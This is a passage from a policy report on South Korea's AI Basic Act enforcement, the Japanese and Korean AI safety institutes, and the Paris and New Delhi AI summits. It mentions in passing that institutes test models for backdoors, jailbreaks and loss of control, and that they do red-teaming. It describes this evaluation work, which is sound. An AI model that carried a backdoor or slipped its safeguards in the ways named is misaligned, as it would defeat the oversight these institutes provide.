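| Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI | A fine |
| Appoint a domestic representative, if required | A fine |
| Label AI output | An order, then a fine for disobeying it |
| Manage the risks of high-impact AI | An order, then a fine for disobeying it |
| Manage the risks of high-performance AI (Article 32) | An order, then a fine for disobeying it |

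Cooley also lists refusing an inspection as a finable breach, but some summaries of the Act do not. This matters for frontier models because officials would struggle to prove a breach without seeing the developer's test results.

The Act therefore allows a quicker fine for a shop that doesn't disclose its chatbot than for a frontier developer that skips its safety tests. The fine of 30 million won is also tiny for a large company. A firm with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the level at which a foreign developer needs a representative, takes in that much about every 16 minutes. In a paper for the Stimson Center, Seungmin Helen Lee compares the fine with the EU's maximum of 35 million euros and recommends higher penalties.

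An order could hurt a developer much more than a fine, because a developer that had to suspend its service would lose its South Korean customers until the suspension ended. But the penalty for ignoring an order is the same small fine, so orders will work best on companies that want to stay on good terms with the government.

### The grace period

The Ministry of Science and ICT's first draft of the enforcement decree, in September 2025, raised the possibility of a grace period. According to the ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the revised draft of 12 November set a grace period of at least one year, during which officials would help companies meet their obligations. The public could comment until 22 December.

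This promise concerned how officials would use their powers and did not postpone the duties, which have applied since 22 January 2026. Eichen warns companies not to treat the first year as "a compliance holiday", because the ministry can still issue orders.

The ministry will also generally postpone investigations during the pause on fines, according to the US International Trade Administration, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Officials can still order a company to correct a breach, but they will rarely look for one.

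That exception makes more sense for high-impact AI than for frontier models. If hiring software discriminates against applicants, the victims can complain and officials can then step in. But Article 32 is meant to make developers find dangers before anyone gets hurt. In the pathogen example nobody has died, so under the published policy officials might not investigate until someone had used the model to cause harm. They could decide that a threat on that scale was exceptional, but the policy does not require it.

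The grace period could end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry promised "at least" a year, so it can extend the period without breaking that promise. In July 2026 Seungmin Helen Lee treated an extension as an open question and argued against one. She wanted the ministry to phase in penalties instead, on a timetable companies could plan for.

Like South Korea, the EU has given companies more time. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) writes in *Drawing Our Company's "AI Map"* that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring software, until December 2027, but kept its August 2026 date for transparency rules.

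### What industry and civil society asked for

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American technology lobby, objected to much of the September draft in *CCIA Views on Proposed Enforcement Decree for South Korea's AI Law*. But it called the requirements for frontier developers "themselves not onerous" and in line with what the industry already did voluntarily.

CCIA objected to using training compute to decide who had the duty. It argued that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had abilities comparable to those of models above the threshold but would escape the rule because its developer had used less compute. The burden would then fall mainly on American companies, which CCIA said might conflict with South Korea's trade commitments.

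A rule based on what models can do might well cover more of them, including DeepSeek's. But CCIA also asked the ministry, if it kept the threshold, to exempt every model made by fine-tuning a larger one. Under that exemption, a company could have added a dangerous ability to an existing model without taking on any duty under Article 32.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, also wanted to abolish the compute threshold. Its paper *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* proposed that South Korea's AI Safety Institute test models after their release and publish the results. The public would learn more from independent tests than from a developer's private report to the ministry. But the tests would come late for the worst dangers, because anyone could already be using the model.

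ITIF called for a grace period in which companies would receive warnings or guidance before any fine. It also wanted penalties to match the severity of the breach, with heavier ones for repeated or systemic failures.

South Korean businesses mainly wanted more time to comply. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 local AI start-ups said they did not feel ready. At least one lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029. Much of the pressure for delay came from companies that Article 32 would never affect.

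The US government advises American exporters to prepare notices in Korean, document their safeguards and check whether their models fall into one of the three categories. This advice shows that Washington took the Act seriously as a condition of doing business. It contains no request for South Korea to change anything, so it is not evidence of official pressure to weaken the Act.

Civil society groups thought the Act was already too weak. According to Seungmin Helen Lee, they objected to ineffective thresholds and a lack of consequences for companies, while South Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree was unclear and would leave loopholes. Her example is Grok, a model from the American company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The AI Basic Act would require a label on such an image but would not otherwise help the person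 in it.

Lee's examples of harm are impersonation, fraud and sexual deepfakes, which already have clear victims. Stronger rules on these would have made the Act more useful to many people but might not have addressed weapons or loss of control.

### How the rules changed before January 2026

The ministry agreed to some of these requests and refused others.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
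| Delay enforcement | CCIA, ITIF and South Korean businesses | No fines for at least a year |
| Stop using compute to select frontier models | CCIA and ITIF | Refused |
| Put all three frontier criteria in the decree | CCIA | Granted |
| Exempt fine-tuned models from the frontier duty | CCIA | Refused where the changes are substantial |
| Make service providers, not model developers, responsible for notices and labels | CCIA | Granted in the guidelines |
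| Abolish compulsory labels | ITIF | Refused, but companies can choose between methods |
| Stop requiring companies to publish their high-impact safety measures | CCIA | Refused |
| Impose stronger consequences | Civil society groups | No increase in the maximum fine |

Putting the three criteria in the decree made the frontier duty slightly more rigid. According to CCIA, the September draft left the criteria to guidelines, which the ministry could have rewritten easily. Now a developer can cite binding text when it argues that its model is no longer among the most advanced.

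The incident rules became stricter. The January guidelines already included the 24-hour deadline for a first report, instead of September's seven days. They count harmful or illegal outputs and loss of control as possible incidents, and call for a team independent of the developer's business interests to handle the response. None of this was binding in January, but the ministry probably would not have shortened the deadline if it had wanted to spare frontier developers.

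The high-impact rules became much narrower. Under the guidelines, a system used in one of the listed fields may fall outside the high-impact category if a person with real authority reviews its output and makes the final decision. For example, a bank could use software to score loan applicants without taking on the high-impact duties if its staff properly considered each case rather than simply approving the score. Eichen notes that human review is only one factor and does not count in every field.

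The Act's high-impact category, which companies had lobbied hard about, applied to hardly any of them in practice. The news agency AJP reported that, according to the government, only self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above, which can drive without human help under certain conditions, currently met the standard.

The labelling rules changed less. A company that marks AI output invisibly must also tell the user at least once, in writing or speech, that AI made it. Some companies complain that this notice defeats the purpose of an invisible mark, according to Cho. For deepfakes in artistic works, a less intrusive label is enough.

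### What took effect in July 2026

Both the Act and the decree had applied since January 2026, but some reports gave the impression that South Korea began to regulate AI on 21 July. *South Korea's AI Regulations Formally Take Effect* (2026), on the Chinese news portal Sina, stated that the decree came into force that day and that the country had fully launched its regulatory system.

The changes that began in July came from an amendment the National Assembly passed on 30 December 2025. Parts of it, including a reorganisation of the presidential AI committee, took effect with the Act in January. The rest needed a revised decree first, which the ministry published in draft in May, as Shin & Kim explains.

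These later parts promote the use of AI. Public bodies must give AI products priority consideration when buying goods and services, and the ministry can confirm which products qualify. The amendment also supports people who have difficulty using AI. The draft decree widened this group to include jobseekers, farmers, women returning to work after a career break and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region. Edaily's *Six Months of the AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the July changes in similar terms.

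The ministry did not start imposing fines in July, and the Sina report itself mentions a grace period of at least a year. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's table of contents for the amended Act still lists the frontier duty, the power to investigate and the article on fines.

### The ethics principles of August 2026

On 24 August the government announced seven national principles for the ethical development and use of AI, including privacy, accountability, safety and transparency. They are based on the three values of human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity. Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reported in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* that the government would add case studies and checklists for particular industries.

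The principles are soft law, and critics doubted that they would change much. "There are no sanctions for not following them," said Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University. An industry official told the same reporter that companies had to do these things anyway.

The principles also contain little about frontier risk. In its introduction to *Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* (2026), the government lists people's growing dependence on AI, unpaid use of creative work, changes to jobs and false information. For humanity as a whole, it mentions strain on resources and the environment and effects on future generations, but not weapons or loss of control.

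The safety principle calls for managing risk according to each system's purpose. This works better for a medical device than for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose.

### Pressure for further changes

Ahn found that lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would loosen the Act by exempting minor uses of AI, such as correcting the colours in a picture, from the labelling rules. Another would tighten it by classifying AI that assigns or manages work as high-impact.

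Two of the bills are relevant to frontier risk. Kim Sung-won's covers high-risk models. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party proposed the other, which would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems. These requirements could help prevent a loss of control even if the agent's model fell below the compute threshold. None of the bills Ahn describes would relax Article 32.

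On 6 November the presidential AI committee decided that the government should generally amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. It made an exception for defence and security, which the Act does not cover and which will get separate legislation (Kim 2026, *Amending Existing Laws Comes First in AI Legislation*). Any stricter rule for commercial frontier models will therefore probably come through the Basic Act. That would save the government from having to write a new law, but it would tie frontier safety to long-running arguments about labels and hiring software.

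Companies and lawyers still disagreed about whom the Act covered. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, asked for 19 changes. It complained that AI used only inside a company faced the same rules as AI sold to customers, as Park (2026) reported in *Even In-House AI Regulated?*. Less than three weeks later, Kang Ji-won warned that the Act might not cover in-house AI at all.

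Both complaints stem from the same unclear definition. If lawmakers clarify it by exempting all in-house AI, as business might like, they would confirm that the law doesn't cover frontier models that developers use only internally. A narrower exemption for ordinary office software would address much of the federation's concern without exempting those models.

At the seminar where Kang spoke, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said that when an AI agent causes an accident after many quick decisions, it may be hard to tell whether the model's developer or the company running the agent was at fault. Kim reported that Jeong wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct what happened. But Jeong urged lawmakers to study the costs and benefits of a rule before adding it, and not to regulate merely because they expected trouble.

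### The effect on the frontier duty

There is little public evidence of how the ministry has used its powers. Seungmin Helen Lee's review of the first six months mentions no investigations, orders, fines or Article 32 safety reports, though she did not set out to count them. Developers send those reports to the ministry, so one could exist without the public knowing. If the government was right in January that no model met the criteria, no developer had anything to report then.

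A lack of frontier cases would therefore be weak evidence that officials were unwilling to enforce the duty. The evidence would be stronger if a model had clearly met the criteria during 2026 and its developer had still reported nothing.

The ministry softened the high-impact rules most. It delayed their enforcement and narrowed their scope, a change that will outlast the grace period. It also gave companies some flexibility on labels. It did not reduce what frontier developers have to do, and it asked them for more on incidents.

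The grace period still temporarily weakened the frontier duty. A developer that crossed the threshold in 2026 and skipped its safety tests would have faced little risk of an investigation, and no risk of a fine unless the case was exceptional. This probably made little practical difference, because the duty applied to few if any developers and the fine would not have worried them.

Most of the weakness in enforcement predates the ministry's softening. The law that the National Assembly passed in December 2024 required an order before any fine for breaching its frontier AI rules, and it capped the fine at an amount a large developer could ignore. This suggests a commitment that was modest from the start more than it suggests a retreat.

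The ministry deserves some credit for keeping the compute threshold when an American lobby warned of a trade conflict. The risk was small because, by the government's account, the rule did not yet apply to any American model. The ministry will face a harder choice in January 2027, when it can begin to investigate frontier developers that have broken the rules but have not yet caused harm.

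## The two AI safety institutes and why they kept their names

A government that wants to investigate a frontier developer needs people who can test the developer's models. Japan and South Korea each opened an AI safety institute in 2024, after Britain did. In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names, but Japan and South Korea kept it. Their institutes are far smaller than Britain's, cannot require developers to provide models, and have produced fewer results from testing frontier models.

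### Japan's institute

Kishida announced the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024 (Akinai, 2026, *Japan and South Korea's AI Safety Bodies Hold First Joint Technical Meeting*). Its office is inside the IPA, a public technology agency under the industry ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five technical organisations take part in its work (J-AISI presentation, 2026). Its director, Akiko Murakami, holds the post part-time and is also an executive at the insurer Sompo.

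J-AISI has no founding statute. Its role as Japan's central body for AI safety comes from a cabinet strategy of June 2024. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls the institute a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules on handling information. It adds that the institute's many layers of management make it hard to act quickly, and that limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit.

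J-AISI is not a regulator and issues no fines or approvals, as JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* notes. It can ask developers to share unreleased models but cannot require them to. It has signed memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic, in October 2025, and OpenAI, in May 2026. The Anthropic memorandum mainly covers sharing information about evaluations, developing tools to measure models' abilities and risks, and discussing future technology. Access to models before release is not among its main items.

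The Cabinet Office's *Direction for Strengthening AISI's Functions (Draft)* (April 2026) concluded that J-AISI lacked the resources to build its own testing tools or evaluate models itself. J-AISI had not checked models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave, or for attempts to steer people's opinions. It relied on national research institutes and contractors for technical work. The draft blamed a shortage of staff and money, and said that J-AISI had ended up producing only guides for companies.

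### The plan for 200 people

On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, on a par with Britain's. The same day, an LDP committee asked for the institute to grow from 30 staff to 60 as a first step. It also wanted foreign developers to give J-AISI their frontier models to evaluate before release.

The government's formal plans were more modest. The Basic Plan for AI, which the Cabinet approved four days later, kept an earlier draft's commitment to double the staff (Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*). The Cabinet Office's roadmap of April 2026 set targets of 60 people by the end of financial year 2026 and 100 by the end of financial year 2028, but no date for reaching 200.

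J-AISI recruited slowly at first and still had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. In February the government had begun asking ministries to lend the institute 13 officials, who would arrive between April and July. Five would work on guidelines and certification in fields such as health care and robotics, three on security, and the rest on administration, foreign liaison and a survey of AI use.

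By July J-AISI had reorganised its six teams into three, one of them for evaluation and research. Its presentation that month included no staff numbers, so it is unclear whether the institute has come close to 60.

Its funding grew faster. J-AISI received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for the 2024 financial year and ¥8.8 billion in the next one, or about $2.5 million and $59 million at the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's paper. The larger sum was to pay for four main things:

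- methods for checking what AI systems write in Japanese
- safety guidelines and checking tools for AI agents
- research on robots that work alongside people
- a study of how to evaluate frontier models, agents and robots before release

Only part of this money is for severe risks, and even the work on testing before release began as a study. Supplementary budgets are also a poor way to fund permanent staff. The LDP committee had asked for stable annual funding, which the Cabinet Office was still considering in April. But the increase is evidence against a Japanese retreat, because the institute had very few resources to cut in 2024 and the government decided to expand it after Britain and America had changed course.

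### South Korea's institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded research body, hosts it. The institute was to have three divisions, covering policy, evaluation and technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*.

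South Korea's institute has a firmer legal basis than J-AISI because Article 12 of the AI Basic Act provides for it. The OECD describes it as a specialised body that protects people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks. But the science ministry, rather than the institute, has the power to demand data from companies and inspect them.

When the institute opened, its director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed that it was not a regulator. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* carried the headline "We Are Not a Regulatory Agency," and he promised to help companies so that safety rules did not become obstacles. ITIF later proposed that the institute test models after their release and that Article 12 be amended to authorise this, which suggests that its authority even to test models was uncertain.

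South Korea's institute opened with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30. In September 2026 the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon revealed that only six of its staff carried out technical evaluations (Kim, 2026, *Major Countries Step Up AI Risk Checks*). Edaily compared those six with much larger numbers abroad in its headline, *AI Safety Evaluators: 200 in Britain, 34 in the US* (2026).

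The comparison with Britain exaggerates the gap. Japan's Cabinet Office also puts the British institute at more than 200 people, but counts only 90 of them as specialists. By that count, Britain would still have 15 specialists for each South Korean evaluator. Estimates of the American body's size range from about 30 to 60 people.

For 2027, South Korea's science ministry planned to spend 27.4 billion won (about $18 million) on AI safety and trust, and more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure. These figures come from *AI Safety Budget 224 Times Smaller Than Performance and Infrastructure* (Park, 2026), which took them from ministry data given to the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee. The safety total is about 0.3% of the ministry's budget and covers all of its AI safety and trust policy, not just the institute.

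The shortage of evaluators is stronger evidence that safety is a low priority than the ratio is, because the ratio partly reflects how much more data centres and chips cost than testers. Edaily's *Only Pressing the AI Accelerator?* (2026) reports that the ministry was preparing a safety plan for December 2026 when Lee Ju-hee raised the figures at a parliamentary hearing.

The small team does work on frontier risks. Jeong visited the institute in October and, in *AI Gets "Stress Tests" Too* (2026), described tests of recent South Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action by agents. In November, Kim Myung-joo told ZDNet Korea that the risks of AI were only beginning and that people who never used it could become victims. He wanted the public to have somewhere to take new worries about AI.

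### Guides, tools and joint tests

J-AISI is best known for two guides for companies, one on what to look for in a safety evaluation and the other on red-teaming. Since March 2025 the red-teaming guide has included a worked example in which testers attack a system that looks up documents before answering. The testers write down what could go wrong, plan attacks that might cause it, carry them out and report the results.

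In September 2025 J-AISI released a free tool that turns the guides into specific test items and sets of questions that a company can run on its own system or adapt. The Cabinet Office says that NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system gives harmful answers, and that J-AISI published it under its own name.

About ten companies then joined a task force to improve the tool. J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists harm to users and damage to a company's reputation among the dangers. These are good reasons for a bank to check its chatbot, but they have less to do with the harms that ministers described in Seoul.

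A larger project, JAI-Trust, is developing benchmarks (standard sets of tests) for generative AI in Japan. It has eight groups:

- bias
- harm from conversations with AI
- false information
- risks in particular fields
- jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards
- information leaks
- agents
- security

The last four groups could reveal weaknesses that matter for frontier risk. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin is not safe if a simple jailbreak makes it answer. But none of the eight groups is specifically about biological or chemical weapons. The Cabinet Office's roadmap does include tests of whether a model will help with such weapons, along with tests on deepfakes and copyright.

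Japan has also led work on joint testing in the international network of institutes. In a joint test, several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their results. This can show whether a difference comes from the model or from how one institute ran its test. In June 2025 the network published a report on testing models in different languages, and in July it published another on its third exercise, which dealt with agents.

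If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Korean, an English-only test will miss the problem, and the developer may never learn of it. Japan and South Korea can contribute to frontier safety by testing models in Japanese and Korean, even if they don't build a frontier model themselves. But the language exercise was meant to improve test methods, so it could not replace a full assessment of a new model before release.

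### The first Japan–South Korea workshop

The two institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, nearly two years after the South Korean one opened. Akinai reports that thirty people took part.

On the first day, the South Koreans presented their policy research and evaluations of models and systems. The Japanese spoke about trials in health care and robotics, ways to certify AI products, and data. On the second day, the Japanese explained JAI-Trust, and both sides discussed tests that account for different languages and cultures. The South Koreans then presented their red-teaming of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

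The institutes could learn from each other, since the worked example in Japan's red-teaming guide covers only text. But J-AISI announced no signed agreement, joint test or date for another meeting. The workshop is good evidence that the technical staff wanted to cooperate, though it does little to show a shared policy on frontier risk.

### How Britain, America and the network changed their names

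Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. Japan's Cabinet Office describes this as a shift in focus from the transparency, robustness and reliability of models to their possible use in cyberattacks, chemical attacks and crime.

On 3 June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Cabinet Office describes CAISI's new priorities as national security and American competitiveness, including tests of AI systems from rival countries.

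Britain's renamed institute kept working on loss of control as well as crime and cyberattacks. In July 2025 it and its Canadian counterpart launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about ¥3 billion for research on keeping AI's behaviour in line with human values.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the international network also renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. In the network's November 2024 mission statement, published by the Government of Canada, the members had promised to advance AI safety, building on the Seoul Statement of Intent.

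The UK government said the name change reflected the network's long-term priorities and the speed of AI development. Its announcement mentioned safety only when giving the old name, and it presented testing as a way to build public trust and so help people adopt AI.

In 2026, the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide advises outside testers on four steps.

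1. Decide what the test is meant to find out, and choose benchmarks that fit.
2. Use settings and scoring rules that allow a fair comparison with other tests.
3. Keep adjusting the approach until the model performs as well as it can.
4. Keep proper records and look for faults in the test itself.

The third step is especially important for dangerous abilities. A model may fail at a hacking task because the tester gave it poor instructions, and a criminal who gives it better ones might succeed. The network's next guidance was to focus on agents.

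### Why Tokyo and Seoul kept "safety"

There are four plausible explanations for why Japan and South Korea did not follow Britain and America in renaming their AI safety institutes. Some documented facts support each explanation, but whether it influenced either government's decision is a matter of inference.

| Explanation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The law fixes the name | South Korea's Act names the institute, while J-AISI has no founding statute | The wording discouraged Seoul from changing it |
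| The mandate did not change | J-AISI already counts security as part of AI safety | Officials saw no need for a new name |
| The words have a different meaning | The Korean name uses a native term, while the Japanese name borrows the English words | Translation influenced the decision |
| The governments wanted to send a signal | Japanese officials knew about both foreign name changes | Tokyo or Seoul wanted to set itself apart |

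The legal explanation fits South Korea well. The National Assembly wrote the name into the Act before either foreign institute changed its own, so a later government would probably have needed an amendment to change it. Lawmakers could have changed the name when they amended the Act in December 2025, but the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of contents for the amended version still has "AI Safety Institute" as the heading of Article 12.

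The unchanged mandate is a better explanation for Japan, at least in 2025. J-AISI defines AI safety as a state in which people are protected from physical, psychological and economic harm, with fairness, privacy, security and transparency. That definition is broad enough for the institute to work on cyberattacks without a new name. During 2026 the Japanese government moved J-AISI towards security work but kept the name, so an institute's mandate can change without its name changing.

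Language is a weaker explanation for why the institutes kept their names, since officials could have changed the name in either Japanese or Korean. J-AISI's Japanese name spells out the English words "safety institute" in Japanese script, and the Cabinet Office treats "safety" and "security" as separate things that the institute must assess. The name does not use *anzen*, the Japanese word for safety, which might seem to cover security too because it forms part of *anzen hoshō* (national security). The Korean name uses *anjeon* (safety), and Korean has other words for information security (*boan*) and national security (*anbo*).

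There is little evidence that Japan and South Korea kept the names as a deliberate signal. The Cabinet Office's paper explains why Britain and America renamed their institutes but gives no reason for keeping Japan's name. Japan and South Korea also belonged to the network when it dropped "safety" from its title. A government that wanted to defend the word would have had good reason to object, but according to J-AISI's report, the members agreed to the new name.

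Japan and South Korea were not unusual in keeping "safety" in their institutes' names. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes still had it in theirs in 2026. The most likely explanation is that Britain and America renamed their institutes to advertise new priorities, while Japan and South Korea had no strong reason to change.

### Which institutes test frontier models

Britain's institute does much more frontier testing than either of the two that kept their names. It tests the most powerful models before release. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, almost three times J-AISI's ¥8.8 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even so, Taylor (2026) asks in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether it is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow.

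The American record is harder to judge. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the US institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. But by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House. It may still be testing models, but outsiders cannot tell how well. In June a House committee approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)), which South Korea's institute already had.

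J-AISI has begun to test models for dangerous abilities. By October 2026 it had measured how well several models could write code that exploits software flaws. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 2.80 points out of 16, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. J-AISI judged this ability to be "limited" in models with public weights.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, but to measure how far open models trailed the leading closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

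The two findings are compatible, but they could lead a government to different conclusions. The Japanese scores suggest that an attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 gets only modest help. The British comparison suggests that attackers may be able to download a model close to today's best closed models within months. A government needs both results to plan its defences. J-AISI could provide more such results if it fills its new posts and gets the role proposed for it in the legislation that Japan began drafting in November 2026.

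## Japan and South Korea at the Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026 summits

Japan and South Korea attended both summits that followed Seoul and signed both declarations. Neither declaration contains thresholds for severe risk, a promise to test models before release or a deadline for safety work. Before the Paris summit, South Korea offered to lead the international network of AI safety institutes, the clearest attempt by either government to continue part of the Seoul agenda.

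### The delegations in Paris

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI rather than concern about its risks. The main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries, and France announced more than €109 billion of investment. Some side events dealt with loss of control. *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a review by the consultancy DGA Group, found that safety, the defining theme at Bletchley, had moved to the side events.

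The National Assembly had impeached President Yoon in December, and the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, led the South Korean delegation. On the first day, he spoke mainly about electricity in a session on the competitiveness and sustainability of AI. The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue* reported his warning that AI already used about as much power as a country and might eventually use ten times more. He proposed South Korea's planned low-power AI chips as the solution.

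Yoo also told the session about the AI Basic Act, a planned national computing centre and AI education. According to the newspaper, he presented the Act as a policy for sustainable AI, although it places a duty on frontier developers. The newspaper reported no remarks by him on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. In separate meetings with American, EU and Singaporean officials, he discussed joint technology development, standards and research funding.

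Japan's role is less publicly documented. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states in *AI Diplomacy* that the country has "actively participated" in all the summits to contribute to international AI governance, but it names no delegate to Paris and describes no Japanese proposal there.

On 11 February, experts at an official side event presented the results of SAFE, a project of the Global Partnership on AI's Tokyo centre. *SAFE Project Outcomes* (2025), from Japan's national research institute for communications technology (NICT), records the presentation. Japanese-backed safety research was present in Paris, but its place at a side event fits the pattern that CSIS and DGA Group described.

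### What they signed, and what Britain and America refused

The Paris statement covers access to AI, jobs, energy and international cooperation. Its main new projects were a platform for AI in the public interest, an observatory for AI's energy use and a network to study AI's effects on work. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. They promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency.

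The statement still calls for AI to be safe and lists safety among the subjects for global reflection, so CSIS slightly overstated the change when it concluded that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But the statement lacks the detail from Seoul. It does not record what became of the ministers' work on thresholds or which companies had published their safety frameworks. According to CSIS, none of the companies with a framework presented it at the summit.

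The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Japan and South Korea are on it, as are China and India, but the United States and Britain are not.

Those two countries refused for different reasons. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, called for international rules that help AI develop rather than strangle it, as quoted in VOV World's *US, UK refuse to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The Americans also reportedly disliked the references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to CSIS. The Asia Business Daily reported that both countries saw the text as regulatory, which does not match the British explanation.

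Japan and South Korea's signatures on the Paris statement are weak evidence that they cared about frontier risk, because the statement required no new safety work. A government with no interest in severe risks could sign it to please France or to support cheaper access to AI. One that cared deeply about them might sign for the same reasons, or refuse because the text was too weak. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries to refuse because it considered the statement vague and unambitious.

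By signing the Paris statement, Japan and South Korea took a different position from the United States, their main ally. This was a small diplomatic sacrifice, but they did not make it for the frontier-risk agenda, since the American objections concerned other parts of the text.

Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement is also an imperfect standard for judging commitment. Its stated reason was closer to the concerns of Bletchley than anything in the statement, but refusing also aligned Britain with the United States. A year later, both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less about risk.

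### South Korea's bid to lead the safety network

South Korea went to Paris with a more relevant proposal than Yoo's speech suggests. *South Korea seeks to lead global AI safety institute network, minister says* (Choonsik Yoo, 2025) reported on 4 February 2025 that the country would propose at the summit to take over leadership of the ten-member network of AI safety institutes. The science minister also planned to discuss an Asia-Pacific forum on innovation with Japan.

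The network came out of the Seoul summit, and one of its three tracks dealt with assessing the risks of advanced AI. Whoever led the network could have helped decide which dangers the institutes tested for and how often they met.

The bid did not succeed in Paris. The United States had chaired the network since its launch, and the members left the chair undecided from the summit until July, according to slides by the Korea AI Safety Institute. Britain became coordinator that December. The Asia Business Daily's report on Yoo's meetings does not mention the bid, so it is unclear how hard he pushed for it. South Korea may also have wanted the prestige of leading an international body, but it offered to do work that the new American administration showed little sign of wanting, and nothing in the French agenda required it to.

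The network's technical work continued with little help from the summit. Japan co-led its joint tests with the United States, Britain and Singapore. The second exercise covered the models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages and included tests of whether a model could assist with cyberattacks. The Korean institute learned from it that graders disagreed about what counted as a harmful answer, translations were imperfect, and automatic scoring had limits. Governments need to solve such problems before they set a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, because two institutes that grade differently could place the same model on opposite sides of it.

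### New Delhi, February 2026

IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and that its stated goal was to turn the discussion towards "demonstrable impact", with a focus on inclusive growth. Delegates came from more than 100 countries.

Prime Minister Takaichi sent a recorded message to the leaders' session on 19 February, and her special adviser Yoshimasa Uno attended in person, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The full text, *Video Message by Sanae Takaichi, Prime Minister of Japan* (2026), is mostly about how countries can build "trustworthy" AI together. She called for an AI ecosystem that minimised risks, "including those related to information security", the only risks she specified. These could include large cyberattacks,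 but she did not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control.

The foreign ministry uses almost the same words about information security to introduce its AI diplomacy, so the phrase looks like standard wording rather than a point chosen for the New Delhi summit.

Takaichi made three announcements.

- An Indian AI company had joined the partners of the Hiroshima AI Process, whose Friends Group now had 60 members.
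- Japan would hold a ministerial meeting of the group in Tokyo in March.
- Japan wanted to host an AI summit itself "at the earliest opportunity".

Takaichi had more to say about safety at home. On 19 December, she told ministers to aim for a safety institute of 200 people. The same day, she ordered officials to prepare a summit in Japan on AI risks and other issues, Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* reported. Two months later, she told the leaders about the planned summit but did not mention the larger institute, her best evidence that Japan was investing in safety.

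The Tokyo meeting stayed close to the New Delhi agenda. Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* described it in advance as a conference on using AI. According to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants discussed both governance and the use of AI in society, and the group announced an action plan for the coming year. Members were to carry out the plan's initiatives voluntarily.

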